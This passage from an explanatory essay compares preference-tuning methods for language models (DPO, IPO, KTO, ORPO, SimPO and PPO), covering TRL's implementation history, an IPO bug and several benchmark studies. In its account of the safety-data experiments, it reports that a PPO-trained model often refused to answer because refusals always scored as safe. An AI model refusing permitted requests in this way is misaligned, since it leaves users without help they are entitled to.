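This let TRL's maintainers take up new methods very quickly. They added IPO in December 2023, two months after its paper. The same release contained a version of KTO, whose paper came out only in February 2024. NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3* lists five more additions to the DPO trainer in a later release. Researchers found DiscoPOP, a loss now on Hugging Face's list, by having language models search for better loss functions. It beat other losses on three tasks in its own paper, and it remains one option among many.

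When a method takes this little work to add, its presence in a library is very weak evidence that it works well, and doesn't even show that people wanted it.

The one-word setting also makes unfair comparisons easy, because a user who changes the word but leaves $\beta$ alone changes the strength of training along with the method. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the hinge loss stops widening the margin at 10, IPO has a target of 5, and DPO has no stopping point.

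### How IPO got a poor first result

Hugging Face used these settings for its own comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, published in January 2024 as *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*. The page that accompanies the code, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, shows a short script that loops over two models, three losses and ten values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs. The models were the SFT version of Zephyr, tuned on UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes 2.5, tuned on OpenOrca data.

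Trying ten values of $\beta$ for each method was much fairer than using one. But the learning rate stayed fixed, and the highest rate that works for KTO depends on $\beta$, so some KTO runs may have been at a disadvantage. The script also ran KTO as `kto_pair`, a version inside the DPO trainer that takes preference pairs, so the comparison didn't test KTO's main advantage, its ability to learn from ratings of single responses.

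IPO had a worse problem. By the usual account, it looked weak in the first results, but TRL was later found to be summing the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, where IPO's inventors had intended an average. When Hugging Face corrected the code and repeated the runs, the ranking changed.

This loss behaves very differently with sums than with averages. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each and $\beta$ is 0.1, which makes the target 5. With sums, the target is a margin of 5 over the whole response, or only 0.025 per token. The model reaches that after a tiny change, and the loss then keeps it from going further. With averages, the target is 5 per token, or 1,000 over the whole response, and training is unlikely ever to reach it. The uncorrected version, which used sums, would therefore have stopped learning very early at many values of $\beta$, and a developer would have seen a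 stable run that produced a mediocre model.

If training cannot reach the target in the corrected version at ordinary settings, the finite stopping point that motivated IPO has little effect, and any gain must come from something else, such as treating long and short responses more evenly.

The mistake was easy to make because IPO's formula, as papers usually print it, contains the probability of a whole response. A programmer who follows it literally will add up the token log-probabilities, as DPO does. The demonstration with three options couldn't have exposed the problem, because the sum and the average are the same when a response is a single choice.

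A user would have been unlikely to notice the error, because a new method doing slightly worse than DPO is a believable result, and people rarely search for bugs behind believable results. Someone who read the first ranking, or got a similar one themselves, would reasonably conclude that IPO was a weak method and stop using it, leaving fewer people to find the error. A careful public comparison exposed it within weeks, but most of the variants in TRL's list have probably never had such a comparison.

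TRL's error in IPO had been corrected, but in March 2024 Argilla was still telling readers to install the development version if they wanted to use IPO, because of "a discrepancy" that it didn't explain. People who installed the latest official release may not have known that anything was wrong.

Errors in TRL also affect the tools built on it, whose users may never look at TRL's code. Axolotl's `rl: ipo` setting, for example, relied on TRL to do the work. When a later TRL version dropped a parameter, Axolotl's developers had to update their code to restore the lost functionality, and at the same time they replaced the setting with an option under DPO. An incorrect loss in TRL would affect Axolotl too, but without causing an error message.

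Copied code is harder to fix. A file in Cerebras's training software offers four DPO losses, including IPO, and is based on TRL's DPO trainer, according to a comment at the top. Axolotl gets a correction to TRL when its developers upgrade, but someone has to notice the correction and add it to a copy by hand. There is no sign that Cerebras's file ever contained the IPO error, but because the file is based on TRL's code, agreement between the two doesn't confirm that either is right.

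### ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model

ORPO, from the Korean university KAIST, goes further than IPO or KTO in simplifying the procedure. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT with preference tuning and has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

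The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. In the second, $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens, so longer responses aren't penalized for their length.

The career example shows how the SFT and preference terms in ORPO's loss compare. At the start of training, the concrete response had a log-probability of −50 and the platitudes −48. Suppose the first is 200 tokens long and the second 120. Their average log-probabilities per token are then −0.25 and −0.40, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.67 and odds of about 3.5 and 2.0. The SFT loss is 0.25. The preference loss is 0.46, but it adds only about 0.05 to the total if $\lambda$ is 0.1. At that setting, ORPO is mostly SFT with a modest push away from the rejected response.

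A developer who starts from a base model can skip a whole training stage by using ORPO, but one who downloads a model that has already had SFT saves much less. The memory saving is also small, and a DPO user can get the same saving by computing the reference probabilities before training.

TRL added an ORPO trainer in version 0.8.2, released in spring 2024, soon after the ORPO paper. According to NewReleases' *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*, the same version added a trainer for CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which, like ORPO, combines an SFT term with a preference term and needs no reference model. The release also included many fixes to the new KTO trainer, so KTO's early users, like IPO's, had unreliable code.

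SimPO (simple preference optimisation) followed in May 2024. It has no reference model and no SFT term, though it usually starts from a model that has had SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a lead that the chosen response should reach.

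SimPO addresses two faults in DPO. First, DPO's margin is a difference between sums over all the tokens, so a long response has more tokens with which to widen it, and Tülu 2's answers did grow longer after DPO. Second, DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, regardless of how likely the trained model is to write each response. In the career example, the log-probability of the platitudes starts out 2 higher than that of the concrete advice. If training halves that gap, DPO treats the pair as correctly ranked, even though the model is still more likely to write the platitudes.

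SimPO scores each response by the model's own average log-probability per token, and the concrete response already leads by 0.15. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, that lead would have to reach 0.5 before the loss fell to 0.69, the value at which DPO starts. SimPO also adds a second setting to tune, and without a reference model, only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model drifts.

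| Method | Fault in DPO | Data | Reference model | First form in TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Margin grows without limit | Pairs | Yes | Setting in DPO trainer |
| KTO | Needs pairs | Single ratings | Yes | Setting in DPO trainer, for pairs only |
| ORPO | Needs SFT and a reference model | Pairs | No | Own trainer |
| SimPO | Favours length, ignores what the model would write | Pairs | No | Setting in CPO trainer |

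### Does the choice of loss matter much?

In one of the first independent comparisons, *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr's SFT model on the same 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each of DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, and tested the results on 13 benchmarks. KTO came first on MT-Bench and on every academic test except MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Its lead was most noticeable in school mathematics. In reasoning, the four methods scored close to one another and to the SFT-only model.

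Hugging Face had run almost the same test, with Zephyr's SFT model, UltraFeedback and MT-Bench. According to Argilla, IPO did best in that test, but its advantage didn't carry over to OpenHermes. So two teams using nearly the same model and data ranked different methods first. The version of KTO, the settings and the amount of training could each have changed the result, and small differences on MT-Bench may be noise. I would not choose a method based on either ranking.

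Lambert argued in late 2023 that Zephyr and Tülu 2 succeeded more because of their data than their optimiser. Saeidi and colleagues also applied each loss directly to Mistral 7B without the SFT stage, so their MMLU scores allow a rough test of this claim.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.14 | 62.44 | 62.31 | 62.61 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 59.88 | 59.87 | 59.53 | 59.14 |

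Changing the loss moves the score by less than one point in either row, while changing the starting model moves it by about three. The score was 60.92 after SFT alone, and each of the four methods lowered it slightly when applied after SFT. But MMLU mostly measures what a model learned before any of this training, so its results were likely to support Lambert's claim.

Zephyr scored more than a point higher than the 7B Tülu 2 model on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, although their DPO stages were nearly the same. The gap comes from their different base models and SFT data. Few people have claimed that changing the loss on the same model produces a gain that large.

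Changing the preference data can also help more than changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering the pairs worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The claim fails when developers skip SFT. Saeidi and colleagues found that without SFT, DPO and IPO did badly on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO did about as well as they had with it. CPO probably held up because it has a built-in SFT term, which trains the model to write the chosen responses, whereas DPO only trains the model to separate them from the rejected ones. ORPO also has an SFT term and might have held up too, but this comparison didn't include it.

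The team also found that every method scored best on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. If that holds more widely, many people were training on several times more data than they needed, and a developer could learn more from trying a smaller, better selection of pairs than another loss function.

Lambert seems to be right about the common case, in which a developer has an SFT model and a file of preference pairs. The choice of loss matters more in unusual cases, and most when a developer has only single ratings, because it then determines whether the data is usable.

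### Who else implemented them?

The successors had spread much less widely than DPO by March 2026. In Hugging Face's comparison of nine post-training tools, only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offered KTO and ORPO, and LLaMA-Factory relied on TRL for both. Only TRL and a research library called OAT offered IPO and SimPO.

Among these nine tools, nobody outside TRL had written and maintained an implementation of KTO or ORPO. The comparison is small and leaves out the code that the inventors released, but there is a sharp contrast with DPO, which several teams thought worth implementing.

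### What lasted

A method with few users can get stuck in TRL's experimental part, because promotion to the stable part depends partly on use. Hugging Face's *Experimental* page warns that anything there may change or disappear in any release. Maintainers may also leave its bugs unfixed, and they advise against relying on it for production work. These warnings discourage people from trying the method, which leaves no demand to justify promoting it.

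Hugging Face's *Releases* show that TRL's maintainers had moved ORPO, CPO and PPO to the library's experimental part by December 2025, before version 1.0. The Python package index page *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026) dates that version to 30 March 2026, one day before Hugging Face announced it. In that release, the maintainers moved KTO to the experimental part but kept DPO in the stable part, along with the online methods GRPO and RLOO.

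| Method | Version 1.0, March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stable | Stable in August |
| IPO | Setting in the stable DPO trainer | Unchanged |
| KTO | Experimental | Stable by late August |
| ORPO | Experimental | Experimental in June |
| SimPO | Setting in the experimental CPO trainer | CPO experimental in June |
| PPO | Experimental | Experimental in June |
| GRPO and RLOO | Stable | Stable in June |

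IPO is in the stable part of the table because it is one line in a trainer that the maintainers would keep anyway. ORPO is harder to keep there because it has no reference model and needs separate code. The table therefore doesn't rank the methods by quality or even popularity, and two methods with equally few users could be in different parts of it.

TRL still lists SimPO under CPO, but its DPO trainer can now apply SimPO's main idea, dividing log-probabilities by length. BrownianNotion, a contributor to TRL, proposed the change, and a review of the proposal traces this variant to Tülu 3, AI2's successor to Tülu 2. The option is another one-word setting, `sigmoid_norm`, and Hugging Face credits the idea to SimPO. A developer who uses it gets SimPO's length correction but keeps DPO's reference model, and would probably say they were using DPO.

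KTO is the only one of the four to have regained its own stable trainer. In spring 2026, Hugging Face wrote in the version 1.2 edition of *KTO Trainer* that returning KTO to the main trainers was a high priority and that its code first had to match their design. KTO was still marked as experimental in early June, but by late August the package page for version 1.11.0 listed it among the main trainers again, with its own command for starting a run.

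KTO returned partly because TRL's maintainers had reduced the work needed to keep it. But they chose to do that work for KTO before ORPO or CPO. The most likely reason is that KTO can use single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, though the maintainers haven't said so. Developers with preference pairs can use DPO and usually lose little, whereas those with single ratings need something like KTO.

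## Was DPO better than PPO when the two were compared?

DPO did better than PPO in the first comparisons, which DPO's inventors ran in 2023. PPO did better in most of the larger comparisons in 2024, after other researchers had put more work into tuning it. PPO's lead was small for general chat models and large for programming, and DPO still did better in some of the tests.

### What adopters could know in 2023

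Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the results were. The same classifier had labelled the preference pairs, so the researchers knew the true reward, which is unknown when the preferences come from people. They varied the settings and measured each model's reward and its distance from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO used the classifier's exact scores instead of a reward model's estimates.

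That last result is odd because both methods maximise the same objective and this PPO was trained on the true reward. It can only have done worse because it optimised badly, even though Rafailov and colleagues had tuned it and normalised its rewards. The result may be due as much to the difficulty of running PPO as to the quality of DPO.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time, each at its best temperature. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untuned model, while DPO declined much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

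When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, a narrow win for PPO, and 54% of the time when also asked about conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it agreed better with people's choices.

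PPO could probably have done better on this task. Huang's team later reached a win rate of nearly 80% with a PPO model of similar size, though the starting model and judge were different.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, was closest to what most open developers wanted. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. For PPO, they tried a public model from trlX's examples but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia 2.8B. As a substitute, they used a method that generates 128 responses to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did as well as or better than this method, which is strong but far too slow for everyday use.

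Rafailov and colleagues treated the substitute as a rough proxy for PPO, partly because of their summarisation results. So they had not compared DPO with a working PPO chat model when they reported that it matched or beat existing methods in dialogue.

In late 2023, Starling's developers reported that a preliminary DPO run on OpenChat 3.5, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, brought no significant improvement, according to a passage quoted by Interconnects. They got strong results from online methods once they had found the best settings, and they released a model trained with one of these methods, APA. They suspected that DPO added little because OpenChat had already gone through a similar kind of offline training.

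In Nvidia's HelpSteer paper, PPO did slightly better than DPO on MT-Bench and a few other tests. Lambert objected that the paper's DPO learning rate, 0.000009, was high compared with those of more successful DPO models. It was 18 times the rate used to train Zephyr.

In 2023 a developer could read favourable results from DPO's inventors and two discouraging reports, each of which could plausibly be explained by something other than DPO itself. Lambert considered none of this conclusive. He wrote in December that it would probably take at least six more months to learn how DPO and reinforcement learning differed.

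### How DPO can favour a response nobody rated

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has a weakness that PPO partly avoids. They prove that any policy PPO can produce, given a reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible, also minimises DPO's loss. They also prove that PPO would never produce some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss.

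Their counterexample has three possible responses. Suppose that for the career prompt these are the concrete advice, the platitudes and a bread recipe. The reference model gives the advice and the platitudes a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the recipe. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the advice beats the platitudes. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the advice and the platitudes, DPO's loss is

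$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This formula doesn't include the recipe's probability. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ isn't, no matter how small $a$ is.

| Policy | Concrete advice | Platitudes | Bread recipe | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
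| One of DPO's solutions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last row, the model answers nine out of ten people with a bread recipe, and DPO's loss is as low as it can go. PPO can't end up with this policy because the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a positive factor. The recipe's reference probability is zero, so it stays at zero.

The example shows that DPO's loss permits this outcome, but training might never produce it. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO would raise the score of the advice and lower that of the platitudes, so the recipe would become less likely relative to the advice. The danger arises because responses share the same weights. When Razin's team trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", for example, "Yes" became more likely. PPO doesn't fully protect against the recipe either, because a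 real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, and a reward model may overrate the recipe.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks that chose among eight responses to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the preference data. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applies to any response the model generates, while DPO's loss is computed only on responses in the dataset.

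If this is right, DPO should suffer most when the preference data looks unlike the model's own writing. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 response pairs labeled for helpfulness and safety. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on a general instruction dataset. The model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, and the one trained with PPO did so 99.5% of the time. When they first ran SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. DPO's results also depended on the starting model in programming. On one set of problems, the DPO model solved 12.8% when training started after SFT but only 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model, while the PPO model solved 15.1% and 13.8%.

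Filtering the safety data also helped DPO. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe brought it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8%, but its answers became much less helpful.

The second filter hurt PPO more than DPO. PPO's helpfulness score fell from 5.88 to −8.04, while DPO's fell from 2.46 to −2.86. The PPO model often refused to answer, since a refusal is always safe. On the fully filtered data, DPO was slightly safer than PPO and much more helpful, although the two may have started from different SFT models. Xu and colleagues' main results compare this fully filtered DPO run with a PPO run on unfiltered data, which exaggerates PPO's lead in helpfulness.

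### The settings that made PPO work

Xu and colleagues built their PPO on DeepSpeed-Chat and found three changes that mattered. The first was normalising the advantages, which means shifting and scaling them within each batch so that their mean is zero and their standard deviation is one. The second was using large batches, typically 512 responses instead of 64. The third was updating the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the trained model's weights. A frozen reference keeps pulling the trained model towards its SFT version, which may limit it on hard tasks.

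They added these changes one at a time. The dialogue column gives the average score from a separate reward model not used in training. The other columns give the percentage of programming problems that the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems (%) | Competition problems (%) |
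|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 |
| With large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

In programming, plain PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. A developer who got that result would reasonably have given up on PPO. In dialogue, the changes to PPO made little difference, and even plain PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611 on the same test.

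Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$, but they mention only one learning rate, 0.000001, which is twice Zephyr's. Learning rates had caused DPO's early users a lot of trouble, so there is some doubt about DPO's worst results.

### Dialogue and programming results

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. For programming, they used APPS, which has problems at three difficulty levels, and CodeContest, which is harder. Both include tests that check whether a program works, and PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

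They also tried iterated DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or the tests sort them into chosen and rejected, and DPO trains the model on the sorted responses. The APPS rows below show results for the introductory problems.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score, 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, 7B (%) | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |
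| APPS, 13B (%) | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS, 34B (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContest, 34B (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. That gap could easily be due to chance, but human raters also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%.

At 7B, PPO did slightly worse than SFT on every difficulty level of APPS, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases isn't quite right. PPO's advantage appeared at 13B and grew at 34B, so someone with a small model and a single GPU might have seen no benefit. On CodeContest, the 34B model trained with PPO also beat AlphaCode, an earlier programming model with 41 billion parameters that had scored 16.4%.

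After one pass through the CodeContest data, the DPO model solved no problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Training seems to have broken down, which a lower learning rate or an added SFT term might have prevented. The tutorial author's five-point gain in school mathematics suggests that DPO can work on problems with checkable answers.

PPO also had more to learn from in these tests. It received feedback on whether each of thousands of new programs worked, while DPO learned from a fixed set of right and wrong solutions. This is an advantage of online training, but it doesn't apply to prompts like the career question, whose answers no program can check.

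### Ivison and colleagues separate data from algorithm

In June 2024, the AI2 and University of Washington group behind Tülu 2 published a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They started every run from the SFT version of the 13B Tülu 2 model and changed one ingredient at a time. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories, including factual knowledge and safety, and averaged the category scores.

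The researchers first trained DPO models on 14 public preference datasets. The SFT model averaged 56.8 before DPO. The worst dataset, 2024 votes from visitors to the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, lowered the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score dropped from 91.8 to 58.1. The best, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 61.0. UltraFeedback worked slightly better when they ranked its responses by the average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities than by GPT-4's single overall rating.

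They then compared the algorithms on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from those pairs, so neither method had extra labels.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's human labels | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
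| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five preference datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant. But a developer who used DPO on Anthropic's data would have gained 3.2 points by switching to the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 0.1 by keeping the data and switching to PPO.

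The gap between PPO and DPO varied widely by category. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. It was also 1.3 points better at reasoning, perhaps because PPO models more often worked through a problem step by step without being shown how. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two were within a point of each other. DPO was better at truthfulness on four of the five datasets, and on Nectar it led by 8 points.

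PPO also uses a reward model and unlabeled prompts, which DPO does not. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one. When they used it to pick the best of 16 responses, the gain over the SFT model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO training, however, the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model trained on a larger mixture of data did far better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, but the policy trained with it scored lower, at 61.6.

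The choice of prompts mattered when the goal was narrow. With the 70B reward model and prompts from the training questions of GSM8K, a mathematics test, PPO raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't help overall, and with Llama 3 8B as the base model, it lowered the average score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

Without those extra prompts, PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3, by 64.9 to 64.1 with a reward model of the same size and by 65.8 to 64.1 with the 70B one. One sentence in the paper contradicts these scores by putting DPO ahead, which is probably a mistake.

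### Why fresh responses might help

It isn't obvious why PPO should outperform DPO when both use the same preference labels. PPO's reward model is trained on the same pairs as DPO, so using it to score thousands of new responses adds no human judgments. If the reward model is the limiting factor, online training could exploit its mistakes.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* isolates the effect of fresh responses by leaving PPO out. The Google DeepMind team trained an online and an offline version, both with IPO's loss. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset of responses, while the online version learned from responses that the current model wrote and a preference model judged. On four datasets, the online version won more often at the same distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher. Its lead was largest on summarisation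 and helpfulness. The team tuned settings only for the offline version, which makes the online win more convincing. However, another model decided which responses won, and the team didn't use state-of-the-art models.

The researchers then tested possible explanations for the gap. Online training covers a wider variety of responses, but this alone couldn't convincingly explain it, and the poor quality of the responses in the fixed dataset couldn't either. Ivison's team found something similar in UltraFeedback, where training on pairs written by strong models gave an average score of 57.3 and training on pairs written by weak ones gave 57.5. The gap between online and offline training also persisted with larger models and with a loss that resembles SFT. Offline training did improve when the data was close to what the starting model would write itself, which is roughly what an online method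 uses in its first steps.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggest when training on newly written responses matters. In one experiment, they rewarded a language model for very short responses, which it seldom wrote at first. The model learned faster and did better when PPO trained it on new responses than on slightly older ones. In another, they rewarded responses of about average length, which the model already wrote often, and the age of the responses made almost no difference. When they also made the preference data unlike the model's own responses, the benefit of using newer responses grew.

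For the career prompt, this means a model that already writes concrete advice half the time can probably learn all it needs from a fixed file of preference pairs. A model that almost always writes platitudes has to change more, and its mistakes change along the way. Pairs written by other models, or by an earlier version of itself, then cover those mistakes less and less well.

Most of these tests compared newer with older responses within online methods, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. Tajwar and colleagues also found that methods that make bad responses less likely, as both DPO and PPO do, generally beat methods that only imitate good responses. Four of DPO's six inventors worked on the paper, so by April 2024 even people with reason to defend offline DPO were recommending fresh data.

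In a side experiment, Ivison and colleagues tried to speed up PPO, which spent more than 95% of its training time generating text. They had the model write 512 responses at once and trained on them in groups of 64, so the later groups came from a slightly outdated version of the model. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, barely above DPO's 61.0.

### Does iterated DPO close the gap?

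If training on fresh responses matters most, DPO should improve when it uses them, and in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test it did. Iterated DPO, which trains on such responses, closed about 60% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO. Human raters preferred PPO's answer 38% of the time and iterated DPO's 33%, and rated the rest as ties.

On SafeRLHF, a model trained with iterated DPO gave safe answers 86.7% of the time after one round and 99.9% after three, about the same as PPO. But its helpfulness score stayed near −3, compared with 1.69 for PPO, so it may have become safer partly because its answers contained less information.

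At programming, DPO did worse than SFT at every model size. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper limitation in DPO, because the tests label programs almost perfectly. But the comparison with PPO was uneven. On APPS, iterated DPO used five programs per problem, written by the starting model, and the dataset's own solutions where all five failed. The model trained with PPO went through the problems 16 times and generated new programs each time.

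The DeepMind experiment is better evidence that a DPO-like loss can benefit from online training, since the winning method used such a loss. Developers who want fresh responses may therefore not need PPO itself. They still need a way to generate and judge new responses during training, so using DPO this way takes more than loading a file and starting an ordinary trainer.

### The case for DPO after these results

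PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO but took roughly nine times as long to train. With a 13B model and UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues needed three days for PPO and about 10 hours for its reward model, compared with 9 hours for DPO. In that time, a group could train DPO on several datasets or with several settings and keep the best model. Given how much the datasets differed, that model might well be better than one from a single PPO run.

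PPO's lead is also close to the noise in the scores. Ivison and colleagues report 62.2 for a PPO run on UltraFeedback in one place and 61.7 in another, though they describe the set-up as the same. That half-point difference is larger than PPO's lead over DPO on two of the five datasets.

The two teams that favored PPO used different recipes. Xu's team found that a batch size of 64 could leave a model worse than SFT, while Ivison's team used 64 throughout and saw no improvement from larger batches. Xu's team trained for 5 passes through the dialogue prompts, but Ivison's saw no improvement after the first pass and occasional collapse beyond it. One team updated the reference model during training and the other kept it frozen. Both teams' PPO models beat DPO, so more than one recipe works, but both teams were experienced and had time for pilot runs. Ivison's team also searched over DPO's settings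 and ended up with the learning rate Zephyr had used.

The ranking also depends on the test. DPO won at summarising Reddit posts when its inventors tested it, at truthfulness on most of Ivison's datasets, and on Xu's most heavily filtered safety data. The length of training can also change a result. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for longer, its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising, but its ability to follow exact instructions, such as a minimum word count, peaked halfway through the first pass over the training data.

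On this evidence, carefully tuned PPO usually outperformed offline DPO, by about a point on broad benchmarks of chat models and by much more in programming, where the reward could come from running tests on the code. Some of that advantage probably comes from training online rather than from PPO specifically. The larger comparisons all date from the first half of 2024, and none of the models they trained with DPO or PPO had more than 34 billion parameters, so the gap could be larger or smaller for current models. Researchers were still trying to explain the gap a year later, in work such as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025).

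### Adoption came first

Lambert's guess of at least six months was about right. Xu's and Tajwar's papers appeared in April 2024, DeepMind's in May and Ivison's in June. By then TRL had offered DPO for most of a year. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral had come out in the last three months of 2023, and Axolotl had added DPO around January.

The people behind those releases could not have known how DPO would compare with a well-tuned PPO. Waiting for the results would have given them more reason to choose PPO, at least if they could afford it. Ivison and his colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 2 themselves, seven months before they published the comparison that favoured PPO.

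## What did developers who could run either method choose?

A ready-made trainer saves little work for a company that writes its own training software. In 2024 such companies worked quite differently from TRL's users. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert described the open tools as fickle and disconnected from the techniques used in industry. He said that prominent friends in the field thought the open tools for large-scale RLHF were largely broken.

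### Meta tried both

Meta used PPO for Llama 2. For the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, it combined SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and PPO, according to Interconnects' *Llama 3*. It had dropped PPO by July, when it published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) along with a 405-billion-parameter model.

Meta's researchers say DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. They also say they wanted a fairly simple procedure, because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

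The compute argument is easy to believe at that size. By the earlier estimate of memory per parameter, PPO with four 405-billion-parameter models would need about 14.6 terabytes before generating any text. That would fill at least 182 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, compared with 91 for DPO.

The claim about performance is harder to assess. Meta's researchers make it in one sentence, without giving PPO's scores, and it conflicts with the comparisons by Xu's and Ivison's teams, in which PPO usually won. One possible explanation is that Meta's DPO was close to an online method. Meta repeated the whole procedure six times, and in each round it

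- collected new human preferences between responses from its latest models,
- trained a reward model on all the preference data gathered so far,
- had the best available model write 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest,
- ran SFT on those responses and other data, and
- ran DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.

So Meta still used a reward model and generated fresh responses, and removed both only from the last training step. Someone who downloads UltraFeedback and runs TRL's trainer uses the same loss in a very different procedure.

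Meta also had to adjust the loss. When both responses in a pair contained the same formatting tokens, DPO pushed the probability of those tokens both up and down. Meta's researchers suspected that this made models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly, so they left the formatting tokens out of the loss. They also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the chosen responses from becoming less probable. Their learning rate, 0.00001, was 20 times Zephyr's.

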